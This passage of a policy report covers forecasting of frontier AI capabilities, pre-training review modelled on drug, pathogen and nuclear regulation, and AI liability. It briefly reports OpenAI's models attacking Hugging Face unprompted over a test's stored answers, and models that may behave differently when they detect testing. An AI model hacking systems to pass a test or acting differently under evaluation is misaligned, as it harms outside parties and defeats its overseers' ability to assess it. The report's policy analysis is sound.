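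Ruan and colleagues' results were more hopeful. They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families and found that one measure of general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation between them. Within a family, this measure rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. They could use small models alone to predict some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly. They also used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to work out how general ability relates to performance as an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps), and accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from that relationship.

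That prediction, however, required GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, which nobody has before a model exists. A developer building a larger model in an existing family can estimate those scores from the family's smaller models. For a new family, the method works only after someone has tested some of its models, as *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) points out.

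Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on 38 models, using older models to predict the scores of newer ones. The two best methods started from a model's release date and had typical errors of about 8 and 10 percentage points. Predicting scores directly from compute gave an error of about 12 points. The researchers then forecast scores for January 2026. They predicted that agents would score 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best ones on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix software bugs, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems.

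By April 2026, a new model was close to the maximum score on Cybench. This suggests that the hacking forecast was too low, although it doesn't refute a forecast for January. Forecasts based on dates are also of limited use to regulators because they describe the best model in the world at a given time. Such a forecast would be the same for every frontier run finishing in the same month, so regulators couldn't use it to pick out the one dangerous run among ten.

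*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds to ability as long as the pre-training data stays the same, even if the developer changes the model's size or design. This helps a developer forecast the abilities of a larger model trained on the same data. The developer can't rely on the old relationship if it adds a large amount of new biology or computer-security data, which may be what makes the model dangerous. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites evidence that models with almost identical losses can perform quite differently.

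*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict other models' scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curves. However, it relies partly on scores a model has already achieved during training, so it is better suited to updating a forecast at each checkpoint than to making one before training starts.

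Nearly all of these studies used ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning or programming. The rest tested hacking, and none measured whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Two models that beat the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software, because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for a general release. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking tests into one scale and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

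Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in *finding* flaws. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million of free use, so they may simply have been searching harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, software that people had already checked very thoroughly.

Extending the trend would have led to a forecast of about November for a model this good at exploiting flaws, but it arrived in April. A developer that had its security ready a year before the forecast date would have been prepared if the forecast was off by seven months, but not if it was off by 13.

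Tests partway through development could also have missed the jump. An early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. This weakens the case for replacing forecasts with tests during training.

How surprising a model looks also depends on which trend it is compared with. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz reports the writer Ramez Naam's argument that Mythos Preview's general ability broke Anthropic's own trend but not the industry's, because earlier Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the comparison meant much. If Naam is right, a developer that forecasts only from its own earlier models can be surprised by an advance that competitors' results would have suggested.

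The trend was a good warning of what was coming, though it pointed to the wrong date. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. In its tests, Mythos Preview could carry out multi-step attacks on vulnerable networks that would take professionals days. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, argues that society's response should depend on a model's absolute ability and the direction of progress, and adds that practical impact can jump hugely even when progress on a graph is a straight line. An assessor who checked only whether the next model would be on trend could therefore miss the point at which it became dangerous.

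Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is a second test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into a single scale of general ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Fable 5.2 scored 174, above both the previous record of 169 and the trend. According to Epoch AI's figures, the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162.5 in June, so at that rate the record would have reached about 168 by November. Fable 5.2 was thus roughly six points, or five months, ahead of the trend.

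A forecaster in 2024 could have made a much larger error than either of these. The best conventional model in September 2024 scored about 133, and such models were improving by 6 points a year. Extending that rate to November 2026 gives 146, which is 28 points too low. Between those dates, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and began to rely much more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that progress on the index almost doubled in speed at roughly this time. A trend can be accurate for years and then fail when developers change how they train models.

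A model that scores high on the index isn't necessarily dangerous, or even very useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measuring finished models is also getting harder. If tests of today's models become less informative, so do forecasts based on them.

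### What happens after pre-training

A forecast of the loss covers only pre-training. Kaplan stresses that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan's published figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much such a forecast leaves out. The index in these figures is Anthropic's internal measure of general ability.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Ability index |
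|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1, a reasoning model, scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored lower than both reasoning models, so a forecaster who knew only the losses would have expected the wrong model to be the most capable. Three of Anthropic's models had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

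A developer might be able to forecast the effect of later training separately. Ruan and colleagues used results from weak models to predict the gains that stronger models would get from two simple techniques, including having the model reason step by step. Large-scale reinforcement learning is a much bigger change than either technique, and a developer using a new method won't have earlier results to extend. The developer could try the method on small models first, and should at least make a separate prediction for later training.

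Another large source of uncertainty is an agent's "scaffold", the software that connects the model to tools and lets it check its work or try again. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold, and it solved about 33% of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified. The same model solved 62.2% with the best public scaffold. The 29-point gap is about three times the typical error of their forecasting method. A prediction that a model will solve "40% of the hacking problems" is therefore incomplete unless the developer specifies the tools and how long the model may work on each problem.

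After a developer makes its forecast, outsiders may build a new scaffold for the model, or fine-tune it if it is published. The developer can allow for this by testing its small models with the best tools available and adding a margin to the forecast, but it can't reliably choose the size of that margin without knowing what people will invent.

In *A Moving Target*, Leicht extends this into an argument against comprehensive AI regulation for now. Legislators designed the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and SB 1047 for the methods of the day, but developers soon moved on to reasoning models and to using more compute when a model runs. Leicht points out that nobody could have predicted this shift from public information about where the chips were going. This is a good reason not to write a particular training method into law, but it is a weaker argument against assessments by developers,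 because a company knows when it is about to try a new method.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

Compute is a reasonable indicator of general ability. Pimpale and colleagues studied 38 models of different sizes and found that compute predicted test scores with a typical error of about 10 points, compared with 7 for the best measure of general ability and 15 for release date. But fixed compute thresholds become outdated quickly. In April 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a small model that uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. It scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the 143 that o1 scored when it was the best model in the world 16 months earlier.

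Critics of compute thresholds reasonably object that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous as a large general one. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index even if they are very capable in their own field. A model designed to work with viruses, for example, could fall far below both the compute threshold and the frontier of general ability.

The reply that a threshold only decides who must look closer answers the objection about harmless large models, but not the one about dangerous small models, because the law never requires anyone to examine those.

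A better reply is that large general models tend to reach new abilities first, so assessing them gives everyone else some warning, though it may be short. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, attacked recent versions of Firefox. It used published security fixes to work out how to exploit flaws that users hadn't yet patched, and succeeded against six versions for about $1,000 each. Such attacks had previously taken a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. The experiment came about seven months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 failed against Chrome, so it hadn't necessarily caught up, but it was already good enough to be a serious problem.

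Early warning doesn't work for specialised biology models that are developed separately from general ones. The law would need a different trigger for them, such as the use of biological sequences in training, which Belfield wanted developers to disclose anyway.

A law could also use predicted loss as a trigger. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that perplexity is a better basis for pacing AI development than compute, because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. But each company measures loss on its own private code, so the numbers aren't comparable, and Kaplan warns that a developer could shift the figure by changing how it arranges the training or formats the test. Compute is easier to check, so it still makes sense as the trigger, and the closer review can include predicted loss.

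### Forecasting abilities and forecasting behaviour

A model that can break into computers won't necessarily do so. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensity to use them to cause harm. All the forecasting studies above are about capability.

The risk of deliberate misuse depends mostly on a model's capabilities, because a criminal supplies the intention. Accidents also depend on what the model does without being told to. Nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, and a perfect forecast of their hacking scores would have shown only that they were capable of it. Predicting the attack would also have required foreseeing how they would react to a test whose answers were stored on another company's servers.

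Small models are a poor guide to the dangers of larger ones. A model that can't tell whether it is being tested can't behave differently in tests, so a developer may see no sign of this problem until a larger model has the ability. Behaviour also depends on what reinforcement learning happens to reward, and the developer may still be choosing the reinforcement learning tasks when pre-training begins. Where bad behaviour already appears in small models, Shevlane and colleagues suggest studying whether it gets worse with scale. This could give a useful warning, but a developer who finds no bad behaviour in small models learns very little about larger ones.

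To avoid this problem, they also propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it behaved badly. Developers then need to forecast only the model's abilities. But as models improve, developers using this rule will classify more and more of them as highly dangerous, including many that would have behaved well. The rule is more sensible for deciding how securely to train a model than for deciding whether to train it at all.

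### What an assessment can support

At best, an assessment can support the claim that the planned model will be no more capable than one people already understand. If a developer plans to use half the compute of its last model, with the same data, post-training and tools, experience with the last model is strong evidence for that claim, and the assessment could be a page long. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) offers a way to make such claims about other training runs, by estimating the best performance that models can attain with a given amount of compute, rather than the average. Such an estimate can't rule out that an untried post-training method would do better.

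When a developer trains a larger model using a familiar recipe, it can estimate the probability that the model will be too capable for its security. Suppose the developer predicts that the model will solve 50% of the problems on a hacking test, and its security would be inadequate for a model that solved more than 65%. If its forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, there is about a 7% chance that the model will exceed that threshold. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the chance is about 23%. The developer and a regulator would probably disagree mostly about the size of the error, so the developer should have to publish how its earlier forecasts turned out.

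If the 7% is right, a rule that stopped every such run would be wrong 13 times out of 14, and as in the calculation with ten training runs, false alarms can quickly outweigh the benefits. A 7% chance can easily justify extra tests or tighter access to the weights, which cost much less than abandoning the run, but only an enormous possible harm would justify cancelling it.

If the developer is using new data or a new kind of reinforcement learning, an honest assessment may support only a plan for checks during the run. The plan is still useful because it can commit the developer to testing at set points, including late in post-training. The jump between the two versions of Mythos Preview suggests that surprises can happen at that stage.

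Forecasts are least reliable for the models that it matters most not to train. A model too dangerous for any available security would probably be the first of its kind, with no similar model to compare it to. The developer could make forecasting easier by increasing training compute in smaller steps. In the example at the start, it could go from 10^24 to 10^26 operations in four steps of a little over threefold each, testing each model before starting the next. The three intermediate models would together use about 45% as much compute as the final one, though the developer could recover some of the cost by selling access to them. A law could limit the size of each step without relying on a forecast, but it would have to count reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. Otherwise, a developer could stay within the limit on pre-training and use reinforcement learning to make a much more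 capable model.

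## How other industries review dangerous work before it begins

A developer that raises compute in small steps, testing each model before it trains the next, works much as drug companies do when they first try a medicine on people. The first volunteers get a small dose, and later ones get more only if nothing goes wrong. In the United States, the company may not give even the first dose until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had time to object. Biologists who want federal money to alter a dangerous microbe and utilities that want to build a nuclear plant also face a review before they start. These are better precedents for an assessment before training than aircraft certification, because the reviewer has to judge work that hasn't started yet.

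### The first dose of a new drug

Before testing a new drug on people, a company must file an investigational new drug application. It reports what the drug did to animals, explains how it makes the drug, and submits a plan for the trial. It must also promise to get the volunteers' informed consent and to have an independent ethics board review the study. It then has to wait 30 days before starting the trial, according to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*.

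If the FDA has doubts, it can order a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends a running one (FDA's *IND Application Procedures*). If it raises no objection, the company can start, usually without a letter of approval (UNC's *U.S. Investigational New Drug Application → IND Application Process*). In a 2016 study of one year's applications, Lapteva and Pariser found that the FDA put about 9% on hold. The most common reason is a problem with product quality, such as impurities, followed by clinical and toxicology concerns (NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024)).

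The company also has to forecast a safe first dose and justify it. Suppose rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without ill effects. Under FDA guidance, the company would divide this by 6.2 to adjust for differences between rats and people, giving about 8, and then by at least 10 to allow for any risks the animal tests did not reveal. The first volunteer would get no more than about 0.8 milligrams per kilogram.

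Forecasts of a drug's safety based on animal tests can fail badly. In London in 2006, six men received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that had been safe in monkeys. All six suffered organ failure but survived, and no one else was harmed. The clinic had dosed them minutes apart, and a British expert group later recommended dosing one person first and waiting before dosing the next.

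Because the harm is limited in this way, the FDA can be permissive. It needs to know only that the next step is tolerable, so it routinely allows trials of drugs that will fail. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

### Experiments that make a microbe more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger trait. In 2012, for example, two groups published experiments that made bird flu transmissible between mammals. The experiment creates the hazard, so a review of the finished virus would come too late.

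The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous" work of this kind. It lists seven outcomes, including making a microbe spread more easily, making it resist treatment and reviving an extinct one, and applies where the result could seriously harm society. A project that only *might* produce one of these outcomes goes through a review:

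1. Before applying for money, the lead scientist decides whether the project might qualify and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits.
3. If a funding agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it stays on the right side of the line.
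4. An independent federal board studies these papers, ideally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation. The agency then decides.
5. The institution checks funded work at least once a year. If the research may have crossed the line, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The pathogen policy relies on a forecast, so it has to define how likely a bad outcome must be to count. It covers outcomes that scientists with the relevant expertise would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes those that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The first version of SB 1047 was much stricter. A developer with no particular reason to expect a hazardous capability would have failed its test, but would probably pass one modelled on the pathogen policy.

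The wording matters because the reviewers mostly see what other people send them. An earlier framework from 2017 covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced pathogen of pandemic potential, but never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. By January 2023 the health department had reviewed only three proposals under it, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. That may be because there was very little risky research or because agencies weren't referring it. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that the department couldn't be sure it was seeing everything it should (GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023)). The 2026 policy now lets the board audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists said there was nothing to review, and an AI law could copy this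 check. An institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years over a false answer.

In one respect the policy is stricter than any version of SB 1047. Under the California bill, developers could have complied with good enough containment, but a biologist who wants federal money for dangerous gain-of-function work must submit a plan that changes the experiment itself, because a better laboratory isn't enough.

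The new system was not yet working normally in late 2026. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, suspended projects in June 2025 after an executive order. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that they would stay paused until the agency had its own requirements in place. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, and late that month Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still described the research as paused.

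The pause affected a lot of work that few people would call catastrophic. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants, and an NIH official flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology complained that the stop-work orders covered standard tuberculosis methods that laboratories had used safely for more than 40 years. These look like false alarms, in a field that has far more experience with its hazards than the AI field does.

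Policy changes have added to the burden. Institutions had prepared for a different set of rules, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the White House ordered their replacement the day before (the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). Even some supporters of stricter control dislike the resulting 2026 policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thinks it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

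The government's main tool, its control of federal funding, is also weak outside universities. The ban covers federally funded research, but further action on privately funded research is still pending, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Frontier AI developers raise their money privately, so a condition on research grants would hardly affect them.

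### Permission to build a nuclear plant

Since 1954, American law has required a construction permit for a nuclear plant, even though a half-built plant contains no fuel and so can't melt down. The site and the basic design are very hard to change once the concrete has set.

In the traditional procedure, the utility submits a preliminary safety report on the site, the design and the accidents the plant must withstand. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff and a separate committee of reactor experts review it. The commission then holds a hearing, even if nobody objects. The design doesn't have to be complete. The commission can issue the permit with safety questions still open if the utility has a research programme that should settle them before the plant is finished. The utility later submits a final safety report and needs a second licence to operate.

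Trade unions challenged this arrangement over the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, arguing that the regulator had to be satisfied about safety before construction began. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1961. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side and not the public's. Fermi 1 got its operating licence and, in 1966, suffered a partial meltdown that hurt nobody. People now make Douglas's argument about finished AI models.

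But not all of the history supports Douglas, since people with enough power can still block a finished project. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial operation because the state and county would not accept that people could be evacuated in time.

In 1989 the commission created an alternative in which a utility gets a single licence before construction. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, with the acceptable results, and the utility can't load fuel until the commission finds that the plant has passed them. SB 1047 also had a standard fixed in advance, before its drafters removed it. Fixing the standard early gives the utility more certainty, because the commission can't easily add new requirements at the end.

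### Aircraft, where the design already exists

A manufacturer doesn't need permission to design an airliner or build a prototype. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the company agree on which safety rules the design must meet, and the company shows that the design meets them through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. Salvador's scheme for AI borrows this process but adds an authorisation before training, which has no close equivalent in aviation.

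In aviation, the closest equivalent to a review before work begins is the experimental certificate that a prototype needs before it flies, which can restrict test flights to thinly populated areas. Aviation software is scrutinized earlier. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies have to document it and trace its requirements throughout development. These records help an inspector see why a piece of code is there, but nobody can trace the billions of weights in a language model to requirements in the same way.

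| Activity | Judged before it starts | Judged later | Who is exposed if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human trial of a drug | Animal results, manufacturing, trial plan | Trial results, before sale | A few volunteers |
| Pathogen experiment | Likely outcome, changes to the experiment | Yearly checks | Laboratory staff, then possibly anyone |
| Nuclear plant | Site and design | The built plant, before it gets fuel | Nobody until there is fuel |
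| New aircraft | Conditions for test flights | The built design | Mainly the test crew |

### Laws that followed a disaster

American drug law grew out of two disasters. The first came in 1937, when S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, as *Certified Safe* recounts. No law had required the company to test for toxicity, and the FDA could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could begin sales if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

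Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The usual estimate is more than 10,000 affected children worldwide, of whom perhaps 40% died around the time of birth. *Certified Safe* gives a figure of 17 in the United States, where the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept the drug off the market by holding up its approval. But the law let the manufacturer hand out tablets for "investigational" use, which almost nobody supervised. About 20,000 Americans took the tablets, including the mothers of some of the 17.

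The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 required companies to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people and to get the subjects' consent. The modern investigational new drug application comes from that notice requirement. Companies also had to prove in controlled trials that the drug worked. The FDA had 180 days to decide, and a drug no longer became legal to sell just because the deadline had passed.

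In both cases Congress was already considering a bill, and the deaths led Congress to pass it. A law passed this way may not closely match the disaster that prompted it. The problem with thalidomide was safety, but the best-known part of the 1962 law is about effectiveness, because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating whether Americans were overpaying for drugs that did little.

Other reviews began before a disaster had happened. Congress required nuclear construction permits before the country had a commercial nuclear power plant. Pathogen research got its first major funding pause in 2014, after the bird flu experiments and a series of laboratory lapses had served as warnings. In one of those lapses, government staff mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory.

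### What the reviews cost and what they prevent

The best numbers concern approval of finished drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that about 40 new drugs a year reached the American market in the decade before the 1962 amendments, and about 16 a year afterwards. He blamed the law for most of the fall. But Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed the same law, and found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America over the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Something besides the law therefore contributed, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, though regulation probably still accounted for a large part of the American decline.

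Some of the lost drugs would not have helped patients. After 1962, the FDA reviewed products it had already approved on safety alone, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective.

Delays in drug review also lead to deaths. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) studied a 1992 law that let drug companies pay fees for faster reviews. They estimated that quicker access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. At least over the range of review speeds they studied, the FDA had been too slow. But they studied approval for sale, so their findings are little evidence about the 30-day wait before a first trial, which is short compared with the decade or so it takes to develop a drug.

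The utility behind the newest nuclear reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for its licence in 2008 and got it in 2012. The first of these reactors entered service in 2023, and the project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Construction problems caused much of the overrun, so the regulator was not responsible for all of it. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels. If licensing stopped plants that would have run safely, many people may have died as a result, but nobody knows how many such plants there were.

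Claims that reviews prevented disasters are weaker than any of these. Thalidomide is the most persuasive example, because West Germany, with less than a third of America's population, sold the drug and had several thousand affected children. Yet Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, mainly worried about nerve damage in adults. The review worked without anyone foreseeing the birth defects, because her repeated requests for more data delayed approval until doctors abroad discovered them.

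*Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in American commercial flying between 2010 and 2024, though a collision near Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people. Certification must deserve some credit for aviation's safety record, along with better engines, pilot training and crash investigations. There is no count of prevented outbreaks for pathogen research, and even the benefits of the research are in dispute. In 2023, GAO credited this type of work with leading to influenza vaccines, but its *High Risk Research* (2026) found no broad agreement on how far the work had directly produced vaccines or treatments.

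### Carpenter and Ezell's critique

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a major history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether the agency's methods would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results. They argue that simply copying it for AI would be a mistake, because the "product" is hard to define and the harms are too uncertain for anyone to put sensible odds on them. Risks may also spread from one system or user to others, and many organisations are involved in building and using a model. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval permanently, since better tests and experience with lighter rules could remove some of these difficulties.

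The objection that a model can change after approval is strong against approval before release. A pill in the pharmacy is chemically the same as the pill in the trial, but outsiders can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools the day after a regulator clears it. The objection is weaker against review before training, because a training run is fairly easy to define by its compute, data, location and the people with access. *Certified Safe* similarly argues that developers build frontier models in a standard sequence of stages, to which a regulator can attach its gates. Reinforcement learning has made the sequence less regular, but a developer could report a change of method and ask for an amendment, much as a utility does when it alters a reactor design.

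The lack of an agreed test is a bigger problem. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in July 2026 that the White House was already vetting models without explaining what made a model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. This kind of approval regulation is hard to defend because it doesn't clearly specify the required experiments.

The usual reply is that approval rules lead people to develop the tests. In AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak cite the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The makers of the thousand ineffective drugs had sold them for years without having to discover that they didn't work, which supports her argument. The science of clinical trials was also immature in 1938. But a drug trial measures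 something people can recognise, such as whether patients recover, while a test showing that a model can't help with a biological weapon has to anticipate every way of asking for that help. Requiring evidence will probably improve AI tests without making them as conclusive as a good drug trial.

Carpenter and Ezell's worry about risks that spread is about whether the experiment is contained. The TGN1412 drug trial shows that a regulator can tolerate very inaccurate forecasts if very few people are exposed. A training run could limit exposure in the same way, with no internet access, a handful of staff, frequent tests and a shutdown that works. OpenAI's run in September 2026 was supposed to be contained but wasn't. If thieves take the weights, the model is no longer contained at all, and the right comparison is with an escaped virus.

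A review before training should therefore concentrate on the boundary, which an inspector can examine directly, because past forecasts show that a model's abilities are difficult to predict. Where the boundary is good, the drug approach of permission by default and small steps makes sense. The pathogen approach, which forbids some work whatever the precautions, fits only training runs that might produce something no available boundary could hold.

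Reviewing dangerous work before it begins requires a regulator that can judge the evidence, and established regulators have failed at this. The FAA left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident, where formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts. An AI regulator would start with less knowledge than aviation or nuclear regulators had. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, think that regulators, despite their limited expertise and access to information, are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. They propose starting with broad principles and close oversight, then making the rules more specific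 as the regulator learns.

The small number of frontier training runs should make them easier to review. The FDA handles more than a thousand applications a year for new trials, while an AI regulator might see a few dozen runs and could spend weeks of expert time on each. A 30-day review period like the FDA's need not leave chips idle, since developers usually settle a model's design one to three months before training. But if the regulator can't understand an application within 30 days, a rule that lets training begin unless the regulator objects will allow the runs that most needed further review.

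## How liability, incident reporting and recall work

A regulator with 30 days to object will sometimes let a dangerous training run go ahead, and in most places nobody has the power to object. The law can still be applied later, through lawsuits, incident reports and orders to withdraw a model.

| Tool | What triggers it | Who acts | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm to someone | The victims, then a court | Compensation, and occasionally punitive damages |
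| Incident reporting | An event that fits the legal definition | The developer | Information for a regulator |
| Recall or emergency order | Evidence of danger, with or without harm | A government, or the developer itself | Withdrawal or restriction of the model |

### An AI-assisted attack in court

Suppose criminals get past the safeguards of a hosted AI model and use it to break into an electricity company's control system, causing a blackout. The blackout kills two hospital patients, destroys equipment and closes shops for three days, with total losses of $400 million. The criminals are abroad and out of reach, so the victims sue the model's developer.

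In the United States, victims would usually have to prove negligence, which means showing that the developer owed them a duty of care, took too little care, and caused their losses as a result. To show that it took too little care, they have to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Suppose a better misuse filter would have cost $5 million and cut the chance of an attack causing $400 million of harm from 3% to 1%. The filter would have prevented $8 million of expected harm, so a court could well find the developer negligent for leaving it out. If the filter would have cost $10 million, the developer took reasonable care and the victims get no compensation.

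The developer can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors use the same filter. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards could similarly influence what courts consider reasonable.

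Gabriel Weil, a law professor, points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law doesn't treat refraining from building an AI system as a reasonable precaution. Victims suing for negligence can therefore argue that a developer built its model carelessly, but not that it shouldn't have built the model at all.

Negligence law also leaves many of the losses uncompensated. American courts generally don't compensate a shop that lost trade but suffered no physical damage. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that developers should owe a duty to prevent economic and emotional injury too, when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. That would help the shops if an AI agent had attacked the electricity company on its own, but it is less clear that it would if criminals had directed the attack.

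Causation may be the hardest part. A court first asks whether the attack would probably have happened anyway. Suppose the better filter would have kept the criminals from using any model. If such attacks succeed 10% of the time without a model and 25% of the time with one, then 15 of every 25 successful attacks made with a model needed it, so this one probably did. If the model raised the success rate only from 20% to 30%, 10 of every 30 needed it, and the victims would lose. Courts seldom have such clean figures, but on this reasoning a developer whose model less than doubles the success rate could escape liability for every attack. It could also argue that the criminals would have used a competitor's model.

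The court then asks whether the criminals' own decision breaks the link between the developer and the harm. It may not if the filter existed to prevent this kind of crime. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators who neglect security remain liable for harm done by outsiders, and want AI companies to have similar responsibility.

Strict liability would remove the argument about the filter, but not the one about causation. The law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, where the person responsible pays for injuries even after taking every reasonable precaution. Courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable AI systems the same way, or a legislature could tell them to.

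Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because a developer receives only some of the benefit its model brings. Suppose a model would bring $3 billion of benefits, including $1 billion for the developer, and would do $1.5 billion of harm even with proper care. Society would be better off with the model, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $0.5 billion and wouldn't release it. Negligence can lead to the opposite error. If the developer's $1 billion were the only benefit, the model would do more harm than good, but a careful developer wouldn't have to pay for the harm and would still release it.

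Ramakrishnan would also make some negligence claims easier to prove. When a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong for a person to do, the case would reach a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a good candidate for this rule.

American courts have only begun to hear lawsuits about general-purpose models, including claims that chatbots led users to kill themselves. These cases should clarify some of the law, but a large developer can afford to lose them, so they won't show how liability works when a defendant can't pay the damages.

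European law is moving partly towards strict liability. A revised EU directive makes software producers liable for defects that injure people or damage their property or data. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A companion directive would have made it easier to get evidence from AI companies and prove causation, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

### Weil's plan for near misses

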